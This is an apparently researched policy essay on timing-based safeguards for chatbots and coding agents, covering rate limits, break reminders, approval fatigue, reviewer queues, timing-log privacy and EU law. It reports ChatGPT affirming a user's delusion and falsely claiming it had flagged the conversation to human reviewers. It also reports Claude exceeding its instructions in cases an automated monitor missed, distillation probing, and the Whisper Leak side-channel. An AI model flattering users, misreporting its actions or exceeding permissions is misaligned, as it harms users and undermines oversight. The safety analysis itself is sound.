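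Companies can also keep their thresholds secret, but people can learn about them by testing. One lab described in Anthropic's September report sent over 12,000 requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning, then used the techniques that worked in a larger campaign. Secrecy also prevents honest users from checking whether a company applied its rule correctly, as with OpenAI's break reminders. A reasonable compromise is to publish the kinds of signal in use and a way to appeal, but not the exact thresholds.

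Rate limits may be the most dependable use of pace because they reduce harm without requiring a company to identify anyone, although no practical limit would stop someone who needs only one answer. A limit of 100 requests per account per day would have held Alibaba's 3,500 accounts to 350,000 requests a day, about 12 per cent of the peak. But one in ten Copilot sessions makes at least 100 model calls, so the same limit would interrupt a lot of ordinary work. A company could give higher limits to customers who verify their identity, which would also make banned accounts more expensive to replace.

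### Measuring what pace adds

AI companies have most of the data needed to measure how useful pace is. They could compare harmful accounts with a random sample of ordinary ones on the same product, and calculate the likelihood ratio of high pace among accounts with similar content scores. They should compare coding agents only with other coding agents, or pace would mostly reflect which product someone was using. They should also test hourly rates, daily totals and coordination between accounts separately, because the copying campaigns would look very different on each measure.

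The sample would not have to be very large. Suppose 20 per cent of 832 harmful accounts and 2 per cent of 10,000 ordinary ones exceeded a given pace. The likelihood ratio would be 10, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 8 to 12. Splitting the accounts by product and content score would widen the interval.

If fast activity helped Anthropic find some of the 832 accounts it banned, those accounts are not a fair sample and the ratio is too high. Finding harmful accounts through random reviews of content would avoid this bias, but it would be slow. To measure whether users adapt, the company would need to repeat the comparison after it starts flagging accounts for speed, again using random reviews. Looking only at flagged accounts would miss the people who had slowed down.

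## Do repeated warnings keep working?

A rate limit slows an account down even if nobody is paying attention, but most other safeguards depend on someone reading a message and acting on it. Users get reminders to take a break, programmers get requests to approve an agent's next command, and reviewers at the company get flagged sessions. People may pay less attention to these messages when they come often and are mostly false or irrelevant. Researchers call this alert fatigue.

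### Reminding people that a chatbot is not human

In an opinion paper of February 2026, the public health researcher Linnea Laestadius and the media researcher Celeste Campos-Castillo argued that the reminders some US states require may be useless or even harmful for isolated people. UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful* summarises their reasoning. People who feel close to a chatbot generally know it isn't human but become attached to it anyway. Some confide in it because they think software won't judge or tease them, and confiding tends to strengthen attachment. A reminder could therefore encourage the dependence that legislators want to prevent.

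The two researchers also think reminders could cause distress, because some users take comfort from a chatbot while feeling sad that it is artificial. Campos-Castillo told Higley (2026), in *Ask the expert*, that the danger may be greatest for people who feel they have nobody else, and that in extreme cases a reminder might increase the risk of suicidal thoughts.

This argument rests on studies of attachment to chatbots, not on experiments with reminders, and both researchers call for more work on wording and timing. Their point that users already know they are talking to software is fairly convincing, but the harm they predict is more speculative. Both points apply less well to advice to take a break. The woman who wrote about her brother surely knew all evening that she was talking to software, but she may not have noticed it was past eleven.

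Session length may also be the wrong thing to warn people about. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults who rated their own dependence on AI, suggests that how often people use a chatbot, and how their behaviour changes over time, may indicate dependence better than session length. According to 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025), OpenAI says it measures success by return visits, not session duration. A reminder that gets someone to end a session but doesn't affect whether they return would not lower OpenAI's results on that measure, and it may do little to reduce dependence.

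### What happened when gambling sites interrupted players

Nobody appears to have published a trial of break reminders in a chatbot. The closest evidence comes from online gambling, where companies have interrupted long sessions for years.

*Testing normative and self-appraisal feedback in an online slot-machine pop-up* (Auer and Griffiths, 2015) examines a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive slot games, or about an hour of play. The operator counted games because that was easier than tracking time. The original message gave the number of games played and asked whether the player wanted to continue. Of the 11,232 sessions that reached it, 75 (0.67 per cent) ended there. The operator then added that few people play so many games, that the chance of winning does not rise with time, and that a break often helps. With the new message, 169 of 11,878 sessions (about 1.4 per cent) ended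 there.

The response roughly doubled after the operator changed the wording, but the message changed for everyone at once, so something else could have caused the increase. In both periods, more than 98 per cent of sessions continued. Of the 71 players who stopped at the original message, 59 ignored it in at least one other session. This doesn't prove that the message lost its effect with repetition, because some players may have ignored it first and stopped later.

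A warning can have a respectable effect size even when nearly everyone carries on gambling, which can make reviews of this research sound encouraging. *The Effects of Responsible Gambling Pop-Up Messages on Gambling Behaviors and Cognitions* (Bjørseth, Simensen and colleagues, 2021) combined 18 studies and found a moderate short-term effect on behaviour, with a Hedges' g of 0.51. Hedges' g expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Auer and Griffiths calculated an effect size of 0.42 on a very similar scale for their own result, in which fewer than one extra session in 100 ended.

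The studies that Bjørseth and colleagues combined also varied widely, and some measured whether players kept to spending limits they had set themselves, a different aim from getting people to stop. Another review, *Gambling Harm-Minimisation Tools and Their Impact on Gambling Behaviour*, describes the evidence on generic pop-ups as mixed. Several of the nine studies it covers found no benefit, and one found that negative and self-evaluative messages were associated with more gambling.

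A forced break is harder to ignore than a warning. *The Effect of Mandatory Play Breaks on Subsequent Gambling Behavior* (Hopfgartner, Auer and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned 21,129 customers of Norway's state gambling company to breaks of different lengths after an hour of continuous play. The table gives results for three of the eight groups, all of which saw a message with a log-out button.

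| Forced break | Median further wait before playing again | Further wait in the longest quarter of cases |
|---|---|---|
| 90 seconds | 0.6 minutes | At least 3 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 1.6 minutes | At least 9 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 6.5 minutes | At least 40 minutes |

After a 90-second break, half the players were gambling again within about 40 seconds of being allowed to. The longest break had more effect than its length alone would suggest. But whatever the length of the break, players bet about 20 per cent less after it than before. Hopfgartner and colleagues suggest that this drop may have occurred simply because breaks interrupt unusually heavy sessions, and lighter sessions tend to follow heavy ones.

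Every group had a break, so the trial can't show whether 90 seconds is better than nothing. It also compared breaks of different lengths rather than a player's first break with their tenth, and most players had already experienced the 90-second break. Longer breaks might even backfire. In an earlier laboratory experiment that Hopfgartner and colleagues describe, 141 students played simulated blackjack, and those who had an eight-minute break reported a stronger craving to continue than those who had a three-minute break or none.

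A chatbot reminder that users can dismiss with one click is weaker than any of these breaks. People chat and gamble for different reasons, but if gambling is any guide, the large majority would dismiss the reminder and keep chatting. A company could lock the chat for 15 minutes instead, but that might shut out someone in distress just as they decided to ask for help.

### Making each exchange slower

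Designers can also add friction, or small obstacles in every exchange, instead of interrupting the user once after several hours. In *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (Chen and Gero, 2026), 24 people wrote short paragraphs with an ordinary chatbot and with six altered ones. One required prompts of at least 20 words, another hid its reply after 15 seconds, and a third answered only with questions.

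All six designs increased participants' workload and the time they took. Participants averaged 3.15 minutes with the ordinary chatbot and more than twice that with the 20-word minimum. Writing without any AI took less time than writing with any of the six designs. But the designs also made participants feel that the writing was more their own, and most helped them remember it.

Some participants quickly found ways around the obstacles. One met the word minimum by adding repeated letters, and another pasted the chatbot's earlier text back into the prompt. Participants used each design for only one short task, so the experiment can't show whether the benefits would last for weeks. It was also about involvement in writing, not overuse. Chen and Gero had rejected designs with long waits because the waits seemed out of proportion to a quick exchange and might feel like a punishment.

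### People who approve an agent's commands

Anthropic originally had Claude Code ask the user before it ran most commands. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, and *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the figure was 97 per cent by August 2026. A high acceptance rate proves little by itself, because most commands are safe. But users rejected 39 per cent of the plans that Claude proposed, so they were willing to refuse when the question seemed worth considering.

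About 62 per cent of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests switched off.

To test whether people were reading requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers worked on coding tasks and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. Anthropic's automated check blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

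The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests, while the automated check did equally well throughout. The decline looks like alert fatigue, but fatigue explains only part of the failure, since even fresh testers missed more than four in five. Some of the decline may also have another cause. The testers who got through 50 requests may have been the least careful from the start, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the position of the dangerous command at random.

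The number of approval requests a user has received predicts something about the user rather than the agent. After 50 requests, the user's approval is weaker evidence that a command is safe. A company could use that count to decide when to ask a colleague instead, or when to combine several trivial requests into one.

Anthropic replaced most of the requests with what it calls auto mode. Claude can read files and make edits inside the project without a check. For other actions, a language model first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement, and reasons at length only about those it would block. The model sees the user's messages and Claude's commands, but not Claude's explanations, which could lead it to approve a command wrongly. When the model blocks a command, Claude looks for a safer way to continue. Control returns to the user after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

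In the earlier tests, this system wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of 10,000 real actions. At that rate, a run would reach 20 false blocks after about 5,000 actions on average, so a very long run could return to the user just because of its length. The system missed 17 per cent of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9 to 30 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

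Adding the testers to the automated check would hardly have helped. They refused six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, which would have raised the share caught from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. However, Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had less to lose than programmers working on their own code. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and they might be more attentive if such reviews were rare.

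### People who review flagged sessions

Reviewers at AI companies face a similar problem. In the invented example earlier, a classifier flagged 1,050 sessions, of which 50 were harmful, so a reviewer would read about 20 harmless sessions for each harmful one. AI companies have published little about how accurate their reviewers remain after a long run of false alarms. The experiment with Anthropic's testers suggests that reviewers' accuracy may decline, but the testers were trying to finish another task. Reviewers are there to look for harm, so their decline could be much smaller.

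If reviewers do tire, flagging fewer sessions can help them catch more harmful ones. Suppose that tired reviewers recognise half of the 50 harmful sessions among those 1,050 flags, and so find 25. A stricter threshold might flag only 40 harmful sessions and 300 harmless ones. If reviewers with this lighter load recognised 80 per cent of the harmful sessions, they would find 32, which is seven more than before even though the classifier flagged ten fewer.

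Whether a real company would gain depends on how fast its reviewers lose accuracy. It could measure this much as Anthropic did, by placing known harmful sessions at random points in the queue and comparing how many of them reviewers catch early and late in a shift. It could also group the flags from one session into a single case, so that 30 flags on a novelist's murder scene take up one place in the queue.

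### The Allan Brooks case

Warnings also fail for reasons other than fatigue. In May 2025, ChatGPT persuaded Allan Brooks, a Canadian businessman with no history of mental illness, that he had made a mathematical discovery and that the fate of the world depended on him. The conversation ran to more than a million words and 300 hours (Nolan, 2025, *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*). After about three weeks, Brooks broke free of the delusion with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini.

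Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. After the event, he ran safety classifiers that OpenAI had developed for research with MIT and made freely available, according to Futurism. They repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages, Adler (2025) reported in *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*. *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT’s delusional spirals* reports that, in a sample of 200 messages, the classifiers labelled more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's messages as showing "unwavering agreement" and more than 90 per cent as affirming that Brooks was unique.

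Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem, but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". It is unclear whether OpenAI was running these classifiers while Brooks was chatting, but if it was, their scores led to no action. In either case, the problem was not alert fatigue, in which people start ignoring the warnings they receive, so sending fewer warnings would not have helped Brooks. OpenAI needed a rule for what to do when the scores stayed high, such as moving the conversation to a safer model or asking a person to read it.

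When Brooks realized what had happened and asked ChatGPT to report the conversation, it also falsely assured him that it had done so and that human reviewers would look at the case. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT could not make such a report. Brooks then wrote to the company's support team, which sent him advice on changing the name ChatGPT used for him, followed by more generic replies when he objected. Heavy workloads may have contributed, and Adler notes that OpenAI receives a large volume of messages and that its staff were unprepared for users in crisis. But Brooks wrote after the delusion had ended, so a better answer could not have shortened it.

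The percentages also show why a company can't send an alert for every flagged message. With more than 85 per cent of messages flagged, reviewers would have received many separate alerts about one man when they needed a single alert about the whole conversation. Adler's figures don't show how often the same classifiers would flag ordinary chats. ChatGPT was unusually agreeable at the time, so many harmless conversations might have had high scores too.

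OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT, and that the company had since strengthened its safeguards and begun to encourage breaks.

### A timer compared with a classifier

A reminder every three hours would have appeared about 100 times in Brooks's 300 hours, and by the end he might well have been dismissing it without reading it. A warning triggered by a risk classifier can be much rarer if the classifier raises few false alarms.

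Suppose a man talks to a companion chatbot for four hours every evening and is in serious danger on one evening in the year. A three-hour timer produces one reminder each evening. A classifier catches 80 per cent of dangerous evenings and raises a false alarm on either 1 or 10 per cent of the others.

| Trigger | Expected warnings a year | Chance of a warning on the dangerous evening | Share of warnings that are relevant |
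|---|---|---|---|
| Three-hour timer | 365 | 100% | 0.3% |
| Classifier, 1% false alarms | 4.4 | 80% | 18% |
| Classifier, 10% false alarms | 37 | 80% | 2% |

Habituation, the weakening of a response to a repeated event, should be much less of a problem with four warnings a year than with 365. The timer always goes off on the dangerous evening, but only after three hours, and with the same message the man sees every night. The classifier might respond within minutes and offer a crisis line, but it fails to respond one time in five.

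A false alarm from a classifier may also do more damage than an unnecessary reminder. A message suggesting that the user seems unwell can offend or frighten someone who is writing a novel, and after two or three such mistakes they may distrust a correct warning.

### Why some people would keep the timer anyway

Supporters of scheduled reminders can accept nearly all of this and still argue that reminders are worthwhile even if most people don't stop. If a million users saw a reminder and 0.67 per cent of them stopped, as in the slot-machine study, 6,700 people would stop and everyone else would have to click once. This is a fair point, though some of the 6,700 might return within minutes, and the people most at risk may be the least likely to stop.

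The Brooks case gives them a better argument, which is that a timer doesn't depend on anyone to read a score or decide what it means. OpenAI had built classifiers that could detect the problem, but they protected nobody because no action followed. Adler wants companies to make better use of their safety tools, and he told Nolan that they should also gently encourage users to end long chats and start new ones. A new chat clears the delusional messages from the context, unless a memory feature brings them back.

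Supporters can also point out that companies can make reminders less stale. The longer message to slot-machine players roughly doubled the number who stopped, and in the Norwegian trial a log-out button lengthened the pause after a forced break by 24 per cent. A legislature could fix the interval, which outsiders can check, and let companies vary the wording. These are good reasons to keep a mild reminder, but the effects found in the gambling studies were all far too small to justify relying on one to protect people in danger.

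### A trial of reminders

A company could settle much of this by randomly assigning users of a companion chatbot to four groups for three months. One group would get no reminders, another would get one every three hours, and a third would get a warning when a classifier detected risk. The fourth would get as many warnings as the third, but at random times. Since these last two groups would get the same number of warnings, a higher response rate in the classifier group would be due to relevance. Everyone would still get crisis referrals when they needed them, and the group without reminders could be limited to people in places where the law doesn't require any.

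The researchers should record whether people stop within five minutes, whether they return or open a new chat within an hour, and how much they use the chatbot over the whole three months. They should also measure loneliness and distress, and report the results separately for people who were isolated at the start.

Researchers could measure habituation by starting the three-hour reminders in different weeks, chosen at random for each user. In week ten, some people would be seeing their first reminder while others had been seeing them for nine weeks. If those seeing their first reminder responded more often, repetition would be the likely cause of the difference. Simply comparing responses to the first and twentieth reminders would be misleading, because people who see 20 reminders use the chatbot more, and those who took the earlier advice may have left.

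The trial would need about 3,000 users in each group, counting one reminder per user, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in stopping from 0.67 to 1.4 per cent. Detecting a rise in severe distress from one to two users in 1,000 would take about 23,500 in each group. A trial could therefore be large enough to show that reminders get people to stop, but much too small to detect the harm that Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear.

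## What timing logs reveal and the case for keeping few of them

A three-month trial of reminders would leave the company with a record of when every participant opened the chatbot, stopped writing and came back. People who hold the fourth view, that companies should keep few timing logs, would worry about what happens to that record afterwards. It can reveal habits that users never wrote about, but a company may keep it longer than the messages and show it to more people because a list of times looks harmless by comparison.

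### What someone can learn from a list of times

Suppose the woman who wrote about her brother uses the assistant every day for three months, and someone obtains the times of her messages without the text. If she usually stops at 11.30 p.m. and starts again at 7 a.m., she probably sleeps no more than seven and a half hours. Short bursts at lunchtime and silence for the rest of the working day suggest a job with fixed breaks. If her quiet hours run from 4 a.m. to noon in universal time, she probably lives in eastern North America. If they move five hours earlier for a week, she may have gone to London. A silence that begins every Friday at sunset and ends on Saturday night suggests she keeps the Jewish Sabbath.

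Any of these guesses could be wrong. A nurse in London who works nights and sleeps from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m. would look like an office worker in Hawaii. If the nightly gap in the woman's messages shrank to three hours for ten nights while the number of messages tripled, the cause could be a new baby, a deadline or a manic episode, and an insurer or employer who saw the log might not check which.

Smarr and Schirmer (2018), in *3.4 million real-world learning management system logins*, estimated the daily rhythms of nearly 15,000 students from the times they logged in to a university website. Most students' rhythms differed between class days and other days, and students with larger differences tended to have lower grades.

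Typing rhythm can also reveal signs of illness. In *Computer keyboard interaction as an indicator of early Parkinson's disease* (2016), Giancardo, Sánchez-Ferro and colleagues measured how long 85 people, about half of them with early Parkinson's, held down each key. A score based on those times separated the two groups with an AUROC of 0.81. Typing can also help identify a person. In *Comparing Anomaly-Detection Algorithms for Keystroke Dynamics* (2009), Killourhy and Maxion had 51 people each type the same password 400 times. The best detector, set so that its two error rates were equal, rejected about 10 per cent of genuine attempts and accepted about 10 per cent of impostors' attempts.

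A chat company normally receives a message only when the user presses send, so it has no keystroke times unless its app records them. Keystroke times have no obvious use in monitoring long sessions, so they are the easiest timing data to give up.

The text of the woman's chats would reveal far more than the times. If a company keeps the text, deleting a separate timing log does very little to protect her. The case for deleting the log is stronger when the company no longer has the text.

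### What an outside observer can see

People without access to the company's logs can still see some timing information. An assistant's reply usually arrives a few words at a time, in encrypted packets. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each packet or when it arrives. Microsoft (2025) described an attack called Whisper Leak, which uses packet sizes and timings to infer the topic of a chat. The attacker must be able to watch the network traffic, and could be an internet provider, a government or someone on the same Wi-Fi network.

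McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested the attack on 28 models in *Whisper Leak*. Their classifiers had to pick out questions about whether money laundering is legal from thousands of unrelated questions. The scores below summarise precision across all levels of recall. A perfect score is 100 per cent, and guessing would score about 50 per cent. Each score is the best result from three kinds of classifier.

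| Model | Packet sizes alone | Timing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 100% | 64% | 99.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 77% | 99% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 80% | 80% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 83% | 84% |

For most models, packet sizes alone worked nearly as well as sizes and timing together. Timing helped more when sizes were less informative, as with Claude 3 Haiku, where the two together worked much better than either alone. These models are now old, and the test used only one topic.

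The researchers also projected their results onto traffic in which one conversation in 10,000 is about the target topic. For 17 of the 28 models, an attacker could find 5 to 20 per cent of those conversations without any false alarms. Microsoft cautions that this is a projection, and the test behind it was small, so the perfect precision is much less certain than the leak itself. For four models, precision falls from 100 to 10.5 per cent when the attacker tries to find half of the target conversations. A single false alarm among 2,300 ordinary questions would produce about the same drop. A test of that size can't rule out a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000. At that rate, the attacker would get ten false alarms in every 10,000 conversations and would usually miss the one conversation about the target topic.

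By the time of the announcement, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had added protections. One adds random text to each packet so that its size reveals less. On one model this lowered the attack's score from 97.5 to 92.9 per cent, and two other defences had similar effects on GPT-4o mini. McDonald and Bar Or conclude that no defence they tested protects completely, though they think current techniques probably no longer pose a practical risk when the random text is added.

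These defences don't affect what the company itself stores, and deleting all the company's timing logs wouldn't reduce what someone watching the network can see. An internet provider could also note when a customer connects to a chatbot each day, and learn some of the same habits without knowing the topic of any chat.

### What the companies keep

Most published retention periods concern the text of conversations and the results of safety checks.

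| Data | Company | Usual period |
|---|---|---|
| Saved chats | OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days |
| Temporary chats | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| Developers' abuse-monitoring logs, including classifier results | OpenAI | Up to 30 days |
| Chats after the user deletes them | Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* | Up to 30 days |
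| Chats used for training, with identifying details removed | Anthropic | Up to 5 years |
| Text of chats flagged as breaking the rules | Anthropic | Up to 2 years |
| Safety scores of those flagged chats | Anthropic | Up to 7 years |

Both companies make exceptions to their stated retention periods, for example when the law requires them to keep data longer. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, a court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI in 2025 to preserve chats that it would normally have deleted, including ones that users had erased. A company may therefore have to keep logs longer than it planned, but a court can't obtain logs that the company never made.

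Anthropic's retention periods for flagged chats also make a flag harder to challenge. In the fifth year, the company may still have a score suggesting that someone was dangerous, but not the conversation that produced it. A novelist flagged by mistake while working on a crime novel would need their own copy of the conversation to prove the error.

None of these periods applies specifically to timestamps, so the evidence that companies keep timing longer than text is only indirect. There is better evidence that limits on text don't always cover timing data. Some of OpenAI's business customers can require it to store their content in a chosen region, but this does not apply to metadata and usage statistics that contain no customer content. Anthropic's agreements to keep no prompts or replies do not cover Claude Code's usage metrics if the customer switches them on. Administrators can use those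 metrics to track productivity, so the person reading them may be the user's boss. The Copilot logs, which held timing but no prompts, are another example.

### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI already uses timing in a safety classifier. *Our approach to age prediction* (January 2026) announced a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18. The model uses the times of day when the person is usually active, their pattern of use over time, the age of the account and the age they gave. *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists the general topics they discuss as an input. If the estimate is uncertain, OpenAI applies the protections for minors.

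When the system judges that an account belongs to a minor, it automatically moves the account into ChatGPT for Teens, which restricts sexual, romantic and violent role play and reduces some other sensitive content. Constantin (2026), in *ChatGPT for Teens*, reports that break reminders also appear more often there. The times at which someone uses ChatGPT can therefore affect how often they see break reminders.

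The system misjudges age in both directions. Keegan's *Amid safety failures, ChatGPT’s planned “adult mode” caused concern within OpenAI* relays a Wall Street Journal report that the system classed minors as adults about 12 per cent of the time. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults who were placed in the teen version, but gives no rate.

Even a fairly low rate of misclassifying adults could affect many of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a million accounts give an adult's age and 10 per cent of them belong to minors. If the system catches 88 per cent of the minors and misclassifies 5 per cent of the adults, it moves 88,000 minors and 45,000 adults, so about a third of the people it moves are adults.

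Adults can appeal by sending a company called Persona a live selfie, a government ID or, in some countries, both. OpenAI says that Persona deletes these within seven days, and that OpenAI receives a date of birth or an age estimate but not the image. Once Persona confirms someone's age, OpenAI stops running age prediction on that account. People can also email OpenAI to object to how it uses their data for age prediction.

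This is a better appeal process than most timing rules offer, because users can see which category they are in and correct it. But to correct a guess based partly on when they chat, they have to show their face or passport to another company, and an adult who refuses keeps the restrictions. The prediction can also change with a user's habits, so an adult could be moved to the teen version after a year of using the normal one.

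OpenAI hasn't published how much the times of day when an account is active contribute to its age predictions. It could find out by testing the model with and without those times on accounts whose owners have verified their age. If accuracy barely changed, OpenAI would have little reason to collect a daily activity pattern for this purpose. Verified users aren't typical, though, because many verified their age after the system misclassified them.

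### Who bears the cost of timing rules

A timing rule that applies equally to everyone can still burden some people much more than others. Two users might each write 40 messages of 30 words. One types 40 words a minute and spends half an hour typing. The other controls a computer with eye movements, types five words a minute and needs four hours. A reminder after three hours would interrupt only the second user, though both wrote the same amount. A forced break would be worse, because it would lengthen a conversation that was already slow.

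Counting turns instead would help slow typists but burden people who write in short bursts. Someone who sends 1,200 words as 120 ten-word messages passes a 100-turn threshold, while someone who sends them as eight long messages stays far below it.

Speed and typing patterns can mislead a monitor too. People paste text just as browsing agents do, and someone who dictates may produce a long message almost at once. A person who uses only a keyboard or a screen reader may not move a mouse at all, so a detector trained on mouse users could mistake them for software.

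Rules based on the time of day disproportionately affect people who work at night. Suppose a company flags any chat between 2 and 5 a.m. as a sign of distress. Of its million users, 30,000 work nights and chat during those hours ten times a month, while everyone else does so an average of 0.3 times a month. Night workers would make up 3 per cent of users but account for 300,000 of the 591,000 chats flagged each month, or about half. A closer automated check of each flagged chat would affect them little, but if each flag triggered a message suggesting that they seemed unwell, they would get about ten a month.

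A company could reduce this problem by comparing each person with their own past behaviour, so that the nurse's 3 a.m. chats would count as normal. But that requires a long record of when the nurse is awake. Testing whether a rule burdens disabled users is also difficult, because the company would have to know who is disabled. It could pay volunteers to test the rule. It could also add a setting that lets users say they work nights or need more time, without explaining why. The setting reveals something too, but users choose to reveal it, and one stored preference is much less detailed than months of timestamps.

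### What European law requires

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, requires personal data to be "adequate, relevant and limited to what is necessary" for the purpose it is used for. A company also may not keep data in a form that identifies people for longer than that purpose requires. Message times linked to an account are personal data even without the messages' text. The GDPR sets no number of days, so a company that wants to keep message times for a year has to justify keeping them that long.

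Data about health and religion have stricter protection. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that this protection can cover data that reveal sensitive facts only indirectly. A bare list of times probably wouldn't count as health data, but a company that used it to infer insomnia would find that much harder to argue.

The EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically while they operate. The company that supplies the system and the organisation that uses it must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and marking exams, so these requirements usually don't apply to an ordinary chatbot.

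These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for many systems, but an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as Cooley explains. According to Data Protection Report (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already covers. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives the same date for stand-alone systems.

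The AI Act and the GDPR don't directly contradict each other, but the first requires some logs and the second limits what they can contain. Suppose a recruitment firm builds a high-risk tool on OpenAI's models. OpenAI may delete its abuse-monitoring logs after 30 days, so from December 2027 the firm would need to keep its own logs for at least six months. The AI Act requires the logs to cover events that help people identify risks and monitor how the system works. It requires the start and end time of each use for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, but not for recruitment tools. The firm would probably need to record when the tool rejected an applicant, but would find it hard to justify storing how long the applicant paused before each answer.

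Reminder laws create a similar tension. If a regulator asks whether a particular user saw a notice after three hours, the company needs a record of the session to answer. It could record that the notice appeared without keeping the time of every message. But if the law doesn't define a continuous session, the company may want the full log to defend its interpretation. A clearer definition would therefore protect privacy and make the law easier to enforce.

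### Designs that keep less

Companies can choose among several ways of keeping less timing data.

| Design | What still works | What the company gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Counter deleted when the session ends | Review at turn 50; three-hour reminder | Links between chats; later proof that a reminder appeared |
| Times counted from the first message | Pace and pauses within a session | Time of day; coordination between accounts |
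| Six-hour time bands | Rough patterns over days | Short pauses; accounts that stop in the same minute |
| Exact times deleted after 30 days | Detection of activity within a month | Slower misuse; later audits and appeals |
| Totals for groups of sessions | Measuring whether length predicts harm | Investigating any particular user |

A turn-count trigger needs no stored timestamp. The software counts the turns, starts a closer review at turn 50 and deletes the count when the chat ends. A three-hour reminder needs the start time only while the chat is open. These designs work only when the risk appears within one chat.

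Counting times from the first message is a useful compromise for research. The log would show that the woman paused for 70 minutes, but not that she paused at dinner time or wrote until 11.30 at night. Researchers could still study whether assistants behave differently after a pause, as Claude Code did during its bug. The company would have to store each session without an account name or date. Otherwise, someone could reconstruct the daily pattern.

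Time bands protect privacy less than they seem to. With four bands a day, a 30-day log has 120 entries, each showing whether the person used the chatbot. Anyone who knows some of a person's habits might recognise them from the pattern, and regular use between midnight and 6 a.m. would still reveal night shifts. Deleting the bands after a few days would help more than making them slightly wider.

Detecting patterns across sessions requires stored information. A suspicion score carried from chat to chat needs only a rough date, but finding accounts that start and stop together requires times precise enough to compare. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of someone who sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one will work. The company uses this example to justify its 30-day retention rule for business customers, which took effect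 in June 2026. Anthropic staff member Sholto Douglas, quoted by The Stack, argued that unusual activity is "much easier to detect over hours or days of behaviour".

That is a good argument for keeping some records for days, but not for years. The copying campaigns that Anthropic measured over periods of one to 20 days would all have fitted in a 30-day log. A seven-day log would have shown only part of most of them, though perhaps enough to raise an alarm. A company could test this by running its detector on old campaigns with only the latest seven, 14 or 30 days of data. If 14 days caught nearly as many as 30, the extra 16 days would be hard to justify under the GDPR.

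Group totals are enough for much of the statistical work. For example, the likelihood ratio for long sessions depends only on the numbers of long and short sessions among harmful and harmless ones, which is four totals. To allow for the content score, a company could use ten score bands and five length bands, which makes 100 totals when harmful and harmless sessions are counted separately. Very small totals can still identify people. If a firm with six employees had one flagged session over 100 turns, a colleague might guess whose it was, so the company should merge small groups or withhold their totals.

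### Leaving the log with the customer

OpenAI and Anthropic have also designed systems that leave stored data with business customers. Under OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, customers who want to appeal an alert can choose to share the content. The system does not cover consumer plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Anthropic softened its June rule with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which lets customers keep the data in their own cloud storage. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them.

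These designs change who holds the log but don't necessarily make it smaller. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that the companies' software still has to unlock and read the data, and that neither company had published an independent audit. It also asks whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a case against the AI company.

Employees may even be worse off. A law firm gains control over its confidential documents, but it may also gain a record of when each employee asks for help, how late they work and how long they pause. An AI company has little interest in whether a junior lawyer starts at ten, but the lawyer's manager may care a great deal. The firm could limit this by letting the safety software read the times and showing managers only the alerts.
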